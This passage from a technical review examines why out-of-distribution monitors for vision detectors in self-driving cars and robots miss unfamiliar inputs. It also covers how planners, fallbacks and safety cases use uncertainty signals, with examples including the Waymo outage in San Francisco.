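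Detectors also overlook objects they were trained to find. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested a widely used detector, YOLOv8, on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs rather than street scenes. YOLOv8 found 64.3 percent of the people. The researchers then used several monitors to reject images in which the detector might have missed someone. Each monitor had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning it should reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone.

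Rejecting images by any of three unfamiliarity scores, computed from the detector's features, worked barely better than rejecting them at random. The detector found 65.1 to 65.5 percent of the people in the accepted images. The scores' AUROCs for identifying images with a missed person were between 0.525 and 0.543. Most of these images resembled the training data, so unfamiliarity could not explain the misses.

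Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor, KGFP, on images labeled by whether the detector missed a person. It compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and treats a mismatch as a sign of failure. The detector found 84.5 percent of the people in the images KGFP accepted, and the AUROC was 0.929. The labels alone do not explain the gain, because a monitor trained on the same labels but with only DINO's features reached 69.1 percent.

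Unfamiliarity scores became more useful when the images were very different from the training data. On sketches, the detector found 24.9 percent of the people with no monitor, 29.5 percent with KGFP and 34.1 percent with the best unfamiliarity score. The test with rain, snow and fog is the most relevant to driving. KGFP did best there, raising recall from 66.1 to 71.4 percent, but the detector still missed 29 percent of the people in the images that the monitor accepted.

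## Why do detectors miss unfamiliar inputs?

The monitors in the driving tests missed mild weather, odd combinations of familiar objects, and obstacles that the object detector never reported. Such misses have several causes, and fixing one often doesn't fix the others.

### Probable images that never occur

Generative models often give unfamiliar images a high likelihood when they should give them a low one. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on pictures of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, a difference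 of about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 pixel values. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood, as did the average of five separately trained copies of Glow.

The house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the photographs, but their variance is 11 to 21 percent lower, depending on the color channel. If a model treats each of an image's 3,072 values as normal with mean 0 and variance 1, images with the same mean but a variance of 0.8 have a log-likelihood that is higher on average than that of images with variance 1, by ½ × 3,072 × 0.2, or about 307. For a restricted version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation in which the house numbers get a higher likelihood than the photographs whatever the network's weights are. That would explain why averaging five networks made no difference.

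Fog and blur make pictures smoother. When Bomatter and colleagues added these effects to CIFAR-10 photographs, the likelihood score usually ranked the altered pictures as more familiar than the originals, with an AUROC of 0.33 for fog and 0.26 for motion blur. Random noise makes pictures less smooth, and the AUROC for it was 1.00.

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) traced these results to the distance between a normal distribution's densest point and its typical samples, which is about 55 units in 3,072 dimensions. The density falls with distance r from the center, but the amount of space at that distance grows as r³⁰⁷¹. A normal distribution centered on a plain gray image therefore has its highest density at that image but practically never produces anything like it.

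One proposed test checks typicality using the average log-likelihood of a batch of images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent, the test flagged 42 percent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, the test failed even with larger batches, because the two sets had nearly the same likelihoods.

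A monitor's task is harder when it has to check one image at a time. The table gives AUROCs from Bomatter and colleagues for flows trained on CIFAR-10. DoSE combines three statistics related to the likelihood, and SITN tests the flow's noise vector.

| Score | House numbers | Faces | Fog | Changed contrast | Mean of 19 alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
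| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| DoSE | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| SITN | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Typicality does worse than chance at detecting faces as unfamiliar. The likelihoods of CIFAR-10 photographs vary widely, and those of faces cluster within that range, so a face's likelihood is often closer to the average than a CIFAR-10 photograph's. The images that typicality rated least familiar were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that most proposed remedies, including typicality, still reduce the model's response to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood.

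Other researchers explain the failures by flaws in the model rather than by geometry. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that a model of the wrong form can assign its highest density to a region with no data. For example, a single normal distribution fitted to two separate clusters is densest in the gap between them. Bomatter and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath that also attributes the failures to estimation error.

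A model that fits its data worse can be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, so estimation error can't be the whole explanation for the ones detectors miss. Li and colleagues fitted one normal distribution per class to the features of ImageNet photographs, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving the covariance matrix step by step toward the identity matrix. OOD detection improved at every step.

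Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that even an exact density cannot guarantee that a detector finds anomalies, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose the average brightness v of the training images is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that no brightness is rarer than another. If engineers record v² instead, the density becomes 1/(2v). A dark image with v = 0.1 now has a density of 5 and a bright one with v = 1 has a density of 0.5, although the images have not changed. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can make the density equal everywhere, so that neither likelihood nor typicality can distinguish anomalies from other inputs. They conclude that engineers must state their assumptions about anomalies.

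A change of coordinates does not affect the density ratio in the cost-optimal rejection rule, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor. But computing the ratio requires the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, which is unknown.

### Small objects in large images

Averaging the reconstruction error over all pixels can hide even objects much larger than the 20-by-20-pixel obstacle considered earlier. An object that covers 0.5 percent of the image, with ten times the normal error on its pixels, raises the average by only 4.5 percent.

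Errors on familiar images vary far more than that. Stocco and colleagues fitted a Gamma distribution to the errors of one of their autoencoders. Its standard deviation is 26 percent of the mean, and the threshold for a 5 percent false-alarm rate is 46 percent above the mean. With that distribution, the object would raise the chance of an alarm only from 5 to about 7 percent. The object's pixels would need about 93 times the normal error to push an otherwise average image over the threshold.

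A monitor could score patches of the image separately and use the highest score. With 200 patches, an object that fills one of them raises that patch's error tenfold. But any of the patches could also cause a false alarm. If their errors were independent, keeping the false-alarm rate for the whole image at 5 percent would require a rate of only 0.026 percent per patch. Foliage, shop signs and other fine detail can also have large local errors, so the threshold may have to be high.

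Local scores do not help if the autoencoder reconstructs the new object well. Suppose each training input consisted of two equal numbers between 0 and 1. An autoencoder whose code is a single number can store their average and output it twice. It returns (0, 1) as (0.5, 0.5), a clear error, but it reproduces (100, 100) perfectly, although no training input was near it. The error measures only how well an input fits the regularities that the autoencoder uses, so an input can be far from all the training data and still have a low error. A deep autoencoder trained on road images may likewise learn general ways to redraw edges and smooth surfaces, and these could also work for an overturned trailer.

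Checking whether the code itself is in its usual range would catch (100, 100), whose code is 100, but not a new object whose code resembles that of a familiar scene.

### New objects with familiar features

Li and colleagues demonstrated feature collapse in a network trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.537).

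When a network computes the same features for an unfamiliar input as for a familiar one, the softmax confidence and the feature distance both look normal. An ensemble can fail too, as the five steering networks did when they all followed the fence. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so five networks trained to tell cats from trucks could each learn to detect fur and all confidently call a dog a cat.

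To estimate how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of images correctly labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, an advantage no real monitor has. For networks trained on ImageNet, the classifier still could not fully separate the familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other categories. Its AUROC fell more than 5 points short of perfect even with features from DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network trained on images from across the internet. A nonlinear classifier might have separated the features better, so Li and colleagues go too far in calling this error irreducible, but the result does show that larger networks reduce the problem slowly.

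Even when useful features exist, a monitor may be unable to identify them. Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC by more than 10 points on average by restricting it to the most helpful directions, but they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions. For one network, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the distance worse at detecting textures and the plants and animals in the iNaturalist collection.

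One remedy is to constrain training so that different inputs keep different features, as DDU does. Another is to use information in the features that the last layer discards. Yang and colleagues measured whether the part of the features that does not affect the predicted class's logit points in the usual direction for that class. For an ImageNet network called Swin-B, this score alone had an average AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.840 for the energy score. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-100, it did worse than energy, at 0.753 against 0.803. The score can recover discarded information only if the earlier layers extracted it.

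Developers can also train the network on examples of unfamiliar objects, which can make it learn more features, but the result depends heavily on the examples they choose. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unfamiliar." It correctly assigned bottles and cans to the third class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

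### Two monitors with the same blind spot

How much an OR rule gains from a second monitor depends on how strongly the misses are correlated. If the correlation is ρ, the joint miss rate is

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)),

where p and q are the separate miss rates. With miss rates of 20 and 30 percent, both monitors miss 6 percent of unfamiliar inputs if their misses are independent. At ρ = 0.5 they both miss 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.183, or about 15 percent. The second monitor then reduces the miss rate from 20 to 15 percent instead of from 20 to 6.

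Misses can be correlated even if neither monitor's result affects the other's, because some inputs are harder for both. Suppose half of the unfamiliar inputs are easy and half are hard. The first monitor misses none of the easy inputs and 40 percent of the hard ones, while the second misses 5 percent of the easy inputs and 55 percent of the hard ones. Their overall miss rates are 20 and 30 percent, so if their misses were independent across all unfamiliar inputs, both would miss the same input 6 percent of the time. But if their misses are independent only within each half, both miss 22 percent of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones, which is 11 percent of the total.

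Yang and colleagues argue that many combined scores have this weakness because both parts come from the same features. NNGuide, for example, multiplies the energy score by a measure of the input's similarity to the nearest training images. For one network, these two parts had a correlation of 0.75. CORE, their own method, standardizes the energy and direction scores and then adds them. The correlations of 0.30 and 0.40 mentioned earlier come from the two cases Yang and colleagues plotted.

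These figures describe scores rather than misses, and they may overstate the overlap. Two scores that are both lower on unfamiliar images will be correlated across a mix of familiar and unfamiliar images because both work. For the network where Yang and colleagues had plotted a correlation of 0.30 for CORE, the correlation was 0.08 when computed on familiar images alone and averaged 0.07 on unfamiliar ones. The joint miss rate depends on the correlation of misses among unfamiliar images, which they do not report.

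A low correlation between two scores can also mean that one of them is useless. A method called ComboOOD combines a Mahalanobis distance with a nearest-neighbor distance, and the two had a correlation of only −0.06 on the same network. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.50 there, which is no better than chance, so it added only noise.

The table shows how much these methods depend on the network and on the amount of familiar data available for calibration. Each AUROC is an average over eight sets of unfamiliar images.

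| Method | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, all data | ViT-B, ImageNet, 1% of data | ViT-B, ImageNet, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.815 | 0.448 | 0.778 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.712 | 0.837 |
| NNGuide | 0.815 | 0.800 | 0.795 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.843 | 0.851 |

ComboOOD was the best of the seventeen methods on ResNet-18 but much worse than CORE on ViT-B when both had 1 percent of the training images. One part of ComboOOD is a nearest-neighbor distance, so it lost accuracy on ViT-B, where nearest neighbors failed. But with all the training images, the gap between CORE and ComboOOD shrank from 13 points to 1.4, so much of CORE's advantage in the main comparison came from needing little data.

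Yang and colleagues describe their sum as an OR rule, although a high score can offset a low one. They also tested a smoothed minimum, which is closer to a true OR because one low score is enough to raise an alarm, and a maximum, which works like AND. Averaged over five networks, the sum reached 0.849, the smoothed minimum 0.838 and the maximum 0.827.

### Unfamiliar or wrong?

Tests count an unfamiliar input as a miss if the detector accepts it, even when the model answers it correctly. Li and colleagues examined a language network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar sentence pairs, the detector also accepted more than 95 percent of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. By the usual measure, it failed almost completely. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three labels, so the network may have answered many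 of the accepted pairs correctly.

Guérin and colleagues want monitors to find wrong outputs, so by their standard a detector isn't at fault for accepting the brightened photographs that the network labels correctly. Li and colleagues instead want a detector to estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution. A perfect detector of this kind would flag all the brightened photographs, including the many that the network labels correctly.

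The two positions overlap. Li and colleagues also say that many applications need a network to handle noisy images or a new hospital's scanner, and that flagging such inputs is then the wrong aim. Both groups would want an alarm for an object from a class that the network lacks. In practice, they disagree about familiar objects under new conditions, where the better target for detection depends on how often the module is right and how much harm a false alarm does.

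Li and colleagues also doubt that combining scores helps. They standardized the Mahalanobis distance and the softmax confidence and added them. For some networks, the sum did better than either score alone when the unfamiliar images were textures, but it had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap, neither score contains the information needed to separate them.

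The results for CORE are more favorable. Adding its direction score to energy gave a higher average AUROC than either score alone on all five networks. But the results also support the objection about overlapping features. On SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD sets for ImageNet, adding the direction score lowered energy's AUROC from 0.703 to 0.676 for one network and from 0.715 to 0.701 for another, though it raised the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.831 for Swin-B. Combining scores can therefore improve detection on average but worsen it on the images that are hardest to recognize as new.

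### What familiar data cannot teach

Even a monitor with a perfect model of the familiar data misses some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example, familiar inputs had a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones had a mean of either 2 or −2. The table shows the share of unfamiliar inputs that a monitor catches in that example when it is allowed false alarms on 5 percent of familiar inputs.

| Inputs flagged | Caught if the mean is 2 | Caught if the mean is −2 |
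|---|---|---|
| Above 1.645 | 64% | 0.01% |
| Below −1.645 | 0.01% | 64% |
| Above 1.96 or below −1.96 | 52% | 52% |

Each one-sided rule is the best possible for one mean and almost useless for the other. The two-sided rule is a reasonable compromise, but its detection rate is 12 percentage points lower than the best rule's for either mean.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this limit in general in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call detection learnable if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. They proved that detection is not learnable in several settings, including ones where the two distributions can overlap, and found restricted settings where it is. The restrictions are a form of prior knowledge: in the example, an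 engineer who knew that unfamiliar inputs are always larger than familiar ones could safely use the first rule.

An impossibility result of this kind rules out a guarantee that covers every kind of unfamiliar input, but it does not mean that detectors fail on most inputs. In the example, the two-sided rule catches half of the unfamiliar inputs, and more if they are further away.

### Recognizing snow or coping with it

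A network that recognizes cars in snow probably gives a snowy car nearly the same features as a dry one. This is feature collapse too, but here it is useful. Li and colleagues point out that engineers design networks and alter training images to keep predictions the same under such changes. Using those predictions to detect the changes works against this design.

Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 classifier normally and another with photographs from other categories as outliers. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of new objects, but not of handwritten digits, which look quite different from the outliers. It also reduced accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes by more than 10 percent. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) found that some leading detection methods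 lost about 15 percent of their accuracy when the images contained even slight noise.

Zhang and colleagues explain the loss with a lower bound on the network's error on altered images:

G ≥ C − √(2(L − ln K)) − 2d.

Here G is the average cross-entropy loss on altered images of familiar classes, K is the number of classes, and C is a constant. L measures how far the predictions on new classes are from uniform. It is lowest, at ln K, when the network gives every class the same probability. The last term, d, measures how differently networks of this type can behave on the two kinds of image. As training pushes L toward ln K, the square root shrinks toward zero and the smallest possible G rises toward C − 2d.

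The argument depends on d being small. If a network can easily treat a snowy car differently from an unknown animal, d is large and the bound is uninformative. Zhang and colleagues expect d to be limited because new objects are so diverse that some resemble altered familiar ones. The bound also applies to loss rather than accuracy. With ten classes, a uniform prediction has a loss of 2.30, while a probability of 0.9 for the right class has a loss of 0.11. A network could be much less confident about snowy cars and still rank "car" first. The measured drops in accuracy are therefore stronger evidence of a conflict than the theorem.

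As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose training separate kinds of uncertainty, one to signal new classes and another to reflect doubt about altered images of known ones. They report leading detection results without the loss of accuracy on altered images. The method still trains on outliers, so its success may depend on how well these represent what the system will encounter. An autoencoder or flow that uses only the input does not change the module's training, but it may flag a snowy road even when the module can handle it.

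## How should the rest of the system use the result?

An alarm about a snowy road is useful only if the car responds to it, for example by slowing down. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* that an uncertainty value has meaning only through what later modules do with it. The same value might make one planner steer wide around another car and a different planner stay in the middle of its lane.

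### Working backwards from the driving

Deglurkar and colleagues start with a requirement on the whole system: the probability that the driving cost C exceeds a limit c must stay below α. To turn this into a requirement on one module, they sort the module's outputs into bins l, which describe how its uncertainty relates to its error. By the law of total probability, the system meets its requirement if

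Σ P(C > c | l) P(l) < α,

where the sum runs over the bins. P(l) depends on the module, while P(C > c | l) depends on the planner and everything else that comes after the module. (The full version also averages over types of scene, such as whether the nearest vehicle is within 5 meters.)

The table gives an invented example with three bins and two planners. The tolerated probability α is 0.5 percent.

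| Module's output | Share of outputs | High cost, brisk planner | High cost, cautious planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Wrong, high uncertainty | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong, low uncertainty | 2% | 30% | 10% |

With the brisk planner, the sum is 0.095 + 0.06 + 0.6, or about 0.76 percent, so the system fails. With the cautious planner and the same module, the sum is 0.095 + 0.03 + 0.2, or about 0.33 percent, so the system passes.

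The inequality also shows how reliably high uncertainty has to accompany errors. If the module is still wrong on 5 percent of inputs, the brisk planner can tolerate errors with low uncertainty on at most 1.1 percent of all inputs, so the module must report high uncertainty for at least 78 percent of its errors. For the cautious planner, it must do so for at least 21 percent.

### Two planners for the same forecast

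Deglurkar and colleagues applied this to a driving system, using 12,452 situations recorded in Boston and Singapore. The network Trajectron++ forecasts the path of the nearest road user as a mixture of normal distributions. They tried two measures of uncertainty, the entropy of the most likely component and the entropy of the choice between components, and scaled both to run from 0 to 1.

They also built two planners that use the uncertainty σ. The avoiding planner gives collision risk more weight as σ rises. The lane-keeping planner is meant to rely less on a doubtful forecast and more on staying in the lane, so it minimizes

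σ(collision + goal) + (lane position + heading + effort)/(1 − σ),

where each term is a weighted cost.

The formula does not quite do this. The planner's choice of path depends only on the relative weight of the two brackets, which is σ(1 − σ). This ratio peaks at σ = 0.5 and is the same at 0.1 as at 0.9, so the planner should choose the same path when the forecast is very certain as when it is very uncertain. Deglurkar and colleagues did find that this planner mostly performed best when σ was near 0.5 and worse at both ends. Better calibration of σ would not fix that.

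To measure robustness, they added errors to the road user's latest acceleration and steering rate, then estimated the share of the tested errors for which the average cost stayed below a limit with 90 percent confidence. The overall cost covers collision risk, progress, lane position and effort. The distance cost rises as the car gets closer to other road users. Both costs are relative to a system that knows the other road user's actual future path. The table gives costs without added errors, multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

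| Planner | Entropy used | Overall: errors tolerated | Overall: cost | Distance: errors tolerated | Distance: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 9% | 1.44 | 4% | 0.46 |
| Avoiding | Most likely option | 0% | −0.76 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Avoiding | Choice of option | 8% | 2.90 | 7% | −2.63 |
| Lane-keeping | Most likely option | 100% | −0.49 | 0% | 7.77 |
| Lane-keeping | Choice of option | 100% | −0.19 | 0% | 8.28 |

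The lane-keeping planner tolerated every error in the tested range when judged by overall cost, but none when judged by distance, because it already exceeded the distance limit without any added error. If the distances are in meters, it came about 8 centimeters closer to others on average than the system that knew the future. That average covers thousands of ordinary situations, so it could be small even if there were a few close calls.

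Which uncertainty value worked better also depended on the planner and the cost. With the avoiding planner, using the entropy of the choice kept the car further from others but made its driving worse overall. The 0 percent for the other avoiding design may be partly due to the confidence requirement, since that design's average cost without errors was well below the limit.

### Runway trackers

The other system warns pilots about vehicles on a runway before landing. A detector draws boxes around possible objects and gives each box a confidence score. A tracker then follows the objects from image to image and estimates the probability that each one exists.

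The simplest tracker multiplies the odds that an object exists by p/(1 − p) for each detection, where p is the detector's confidence. Three detections with a confidence of 0.9 multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, which raises the probability that the object exists from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. If such detections are right only 60 percent of the time, the odds should grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, which raises the probability to only 77 percent even if the detections are independent.

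Two other trackers use the mean and variance of recent confidences. One of them looks up how often similar values came from real objects in earlier data, so it can correct a detector that is regularly overconfident. In data from 12 landing scenarios, large errors were more common for all three trackers when the detector was poorly calibrated, but the increase was steepest for the simplest tracker. A better tracker can partly make up for a badly calibrated detector. But the lookup can only correct errors like those in the earlier data, and an unfamiliar scene may produce a different kind of overconfidence.

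Using the detector's uncertainty helped less in a test with brightened and darkened images. A tracker that ignored the detector's confidence kept its miss rate below the limit for 93 percent of the tested brightness changes, compared with 82 percent for the lookup tracker and 22 percent for the simplest one. They kept false positives below the limit for 80, 17 and 0 percent of the changes, respectively. The trackers that used confidence were more robust only in how accurately they located objects. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that no tracker can do much once the detector stops reporting an object.

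Both systems used only output-side signals, forecast entropy and detector confidence. Nobody has yet tested this framework with a signal that combines output uncertainty with an unfamiliarity score. The bins could include such a score, but P(l) would then depend on how common unfamiliar scenes are. That rate is unknown, and the mixture variance depends on it too. The analysis also treats each decision separately, so it leaves out how one maneuver changes what the car encounters next.

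### The price of a fallback

A simpler design replaces the planned path with a safe one whenever uncertainty is too high. Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, tested this on Hydra-MDP, a network that scores 8,192 possible paths and picks the best. When uncertainty exceeded a threshold, the system used the most similar of 20 fallback paths, which the researchers chose for their high average scores. The driving score is

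no collision × drivable area × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress)/12.

The fallback lowered the driving score from 90.3 to between 63.1 and 65.9, depending on the uncertainty measure. The no-collision part of the score rose from 98.4 to at least 99.1, but progress fell from 86.5 to between 8.2 and 13.2. A car that never moved but was otherwise perfect would score 58 under this formula.

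These figures probably overstate how much progress the car loses by using the fallback. One of the measures, cluster entropy, groups 100 candidate paths into five directions and computes the entropy of their combined scores. Sima and colleagues report that it caught 62.8 percent of failures with an overall accuracy of 73.6 percent, and that 15.6 percent of cases were failures. That implies alarms in about 30 percent of cases, two-thirds of them false. Even if the car made no progress in those cases, average progress could not fall below about 56, yet they report 8.2. The fallback must have replaced far more paths than the detection figures imply. The reported driving score is also too high for the failure rate. They define a failure as a score of zero, so with 15.6 percent failures the average could be at most 84.4.

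The paper's own method, Centaur, responds to uncertainty by retraining the planner slightly as the car drives. For each of the four preceding frames, it computes the change to the network's weights that would have lowered the cluster entropy, then applies the average of these changes before planning the next path. The driving score rose to 92.6 with almost no loss of progress. On 229 difficult cases, such as roundabouts and bad weather, it rose from 56.5 to 74.1, compared with 94.7 for human drivers.

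Lower entropy does not make a path safe, though, and Sima and colleagues show a case where the method could not correct a confident mistake. Lowering entropy also removes some of the disagreement that a monitor would use as a warning. All these scores come from four-second plans for recorded scenes, so they don't show what would happen if the car kept driving.

### Turning variance into a safety margin

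A planner can also use uncertainty without any alarm. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, built one that keeps the car clear of a region around each other vehicle. The region contains the vehicle's future position with a chosen probability p. If the forecast has the same standard deviation s in every direction, the extra margin is

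s√(−2 ln(1 − p)).

For p = 0.95, this is 2.45s. A standard deviation of 0.5 meters adds about 1.2 meters on every side. The standard deviation of 5.6 meters from the earlier mixture variance would add almost 14 meters, which could leave the car with no clear path.

Shah and colleagues compared two forecasting networks with this planner in a simulator where other vehicles react to the car. The networks, Trajectron++ and HAICU, have almost the same design, but HAICU can also use the perception system's uncertainty about whether an object is, say, a car or a cyclist. When the networks forecast eight seconds ahead, the planner scored 0.79 with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. When they forecast three seconds ahead, the gap was smaller, 0.72 against 0.64.

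The simulator's data contained no class uncertainty for HAICU to use, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether passing such uncertainty from perception to planning improves driving. It does support the claim that HAICU produces better forecast distributions, because HAICU's forecasts had lower entropy and gave the vehicles' actual paths a higher probability. However, one measure of calibration error was equal for both networks at eight seconds.

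A much cruder forecast, with constant speed and direction for every vehicle and a fixed variance, also did well, scoring 0.72 at eight seconds. Each score has a standard error of 0.04, so HAICU's lead over this forecast could be due to chance.

Shah and colleagues then multiplied the forecast variances by factors from 1/4 to 5. With HAICU, quartering the variances raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut the average time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. The overall score was highest at a factor of 1/3 (0.77, against 0.73 with unchanged variances), but the difference was within the margin of error. With Trajectron++, no scaling raised the score above 0.58. Rescaling changes only the size of the margin around the vehicle's forecast position, so it can't help when that position is wrong.

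### Preparing a fallback before the alarm

Stopping is not always possible or safe. A drone cannot hover forever, and the nearest roof it could land on may be on fire. AESOP, a monitor for robots, compares the current scene with earlier experience and uses a language model to choose among fallbacks that engineers defined in advance. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) object in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* that fixed options cannot cover every scene. While the robot is still operating normally, their system, FORTRESS, works out places to go and dangers to avoid.

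Engineers give FORTRESS general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A vision-language model marks suitable places in the camera image, and another model lists possible dangers, such as high temperature or injured workers. FORTRESS converts these dangers and descriptions of known safe scenes into numerical vectors. It treats a place as hazardous if the place's description is closer to a danger than almost all the safe descriptions are. For example, it may treat a ladder as safe, but it treats a person standing on a ladder as hazardous.

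On a drone, marking landing places took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 4 to 16 seconds, depending on the model. That would be too slow in an emergency, so FORTRESS does both in advance and stores the results. After an alarm, it takes 0.01 seconds to check a location and about 1.3 seconds to plan a route. A car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 17 meters in that time, so it might need to start braking before the new route was ready.

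Ganai and colleagues tested the hazard check with a four-legged robot in a room under construction. The check recognized 82 percent of unsafe descriptions and wrongly flagged 2 percent of safe ones when it used the best of three models for turning text into vectors. With the model that had been best on an artificial dataset about boats, it recognized only 59 percent and wrongly flagged 13 percent, so developers need examples of real hazards to choose a model well. In simulation, FORTRESS produced successful and safe plans more often than a version of AESOP, which does not avoid such hazards on the way to its fallback.

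FORTRESS assumes that some other monitor raises the alarm. If the monitor misses an unfamiliar scene, the prepared plan stays unused.

### When many cars ask at once

Some fallbacks depend on a person being available. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that they can proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. This created a backlog, which delayed some answers and added to the congestion.

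Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's utilities regulator that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours of the outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume, and the company suspended its service 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in more than 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

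Even so, the delays had serious effects. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, that an ambulance lost 40 minutes and that cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires. It also reports over 1,500 stalled cars, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

According to Waymo (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 workers can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, at unrelated times, about 50 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If 829 cars send a request in the same minute, all but the first 280 or so wait more than two minutes, and the last waits almost six.

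A per-car false-alarm rate does not reveal this problem because it does not measure whether the alarms share a cause. Snow or fog could have the same effect on a fleet whose monitors use unfamiliarity scores. Waymo does not explain what triggers a car's request for confirmation, so the event is evidence about the fallback, not about any particular monitor. The company has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests.

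### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and environment. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting measurable requirements for an OOD detector at the start of development, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. Developers should also decide then what the system will do after an alarm, because the response affects the design of the whole system.

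A detection rate alone is a poor measure of safety. If each of 3,000 cars met one dangerous unfamiliar scene a month, a detector that caught 99 percent would still miss about one a day across the fleet. Hodge and colleagues criticize papers that equate in-distribution with safe and out-of-distribution with unsafe. They also note that most research examines the effect on the module but not on the vehicle. The inequality of Deglurkar and colleagues is one way to connect the two.

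Developers have representative data only for familiar conditions, so a safety case can include a general claim about false alarms but not about misses. Developers can still test detection and response together under specified conditions, such as fog of a given density, and claim a result for those conditions. A safety case gives no assurance outside the operational design domain, even if the car drives well there.

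Hodge and colleagues consider two methods of estimating output uncertainty, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, insufficient for most safety-critical uses during operation, but suitable for checking a model beforehand and for systems with low safety requirements. The European aviation guidance also calls for monitoring the model's internal representation, which even a merged score would leave out.

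Alarms can also show that a safety case is out of date. Hodge and colleagues want monitoring to track both individual unusual inputs and gradual changes across many inputs, which may require new training data and a revised safety case. If a monitor flagged 1 percent of images during testing and flags 3 percent over a month on the road, conditions have probably changed, even if nobody can tell which alarms were justified.
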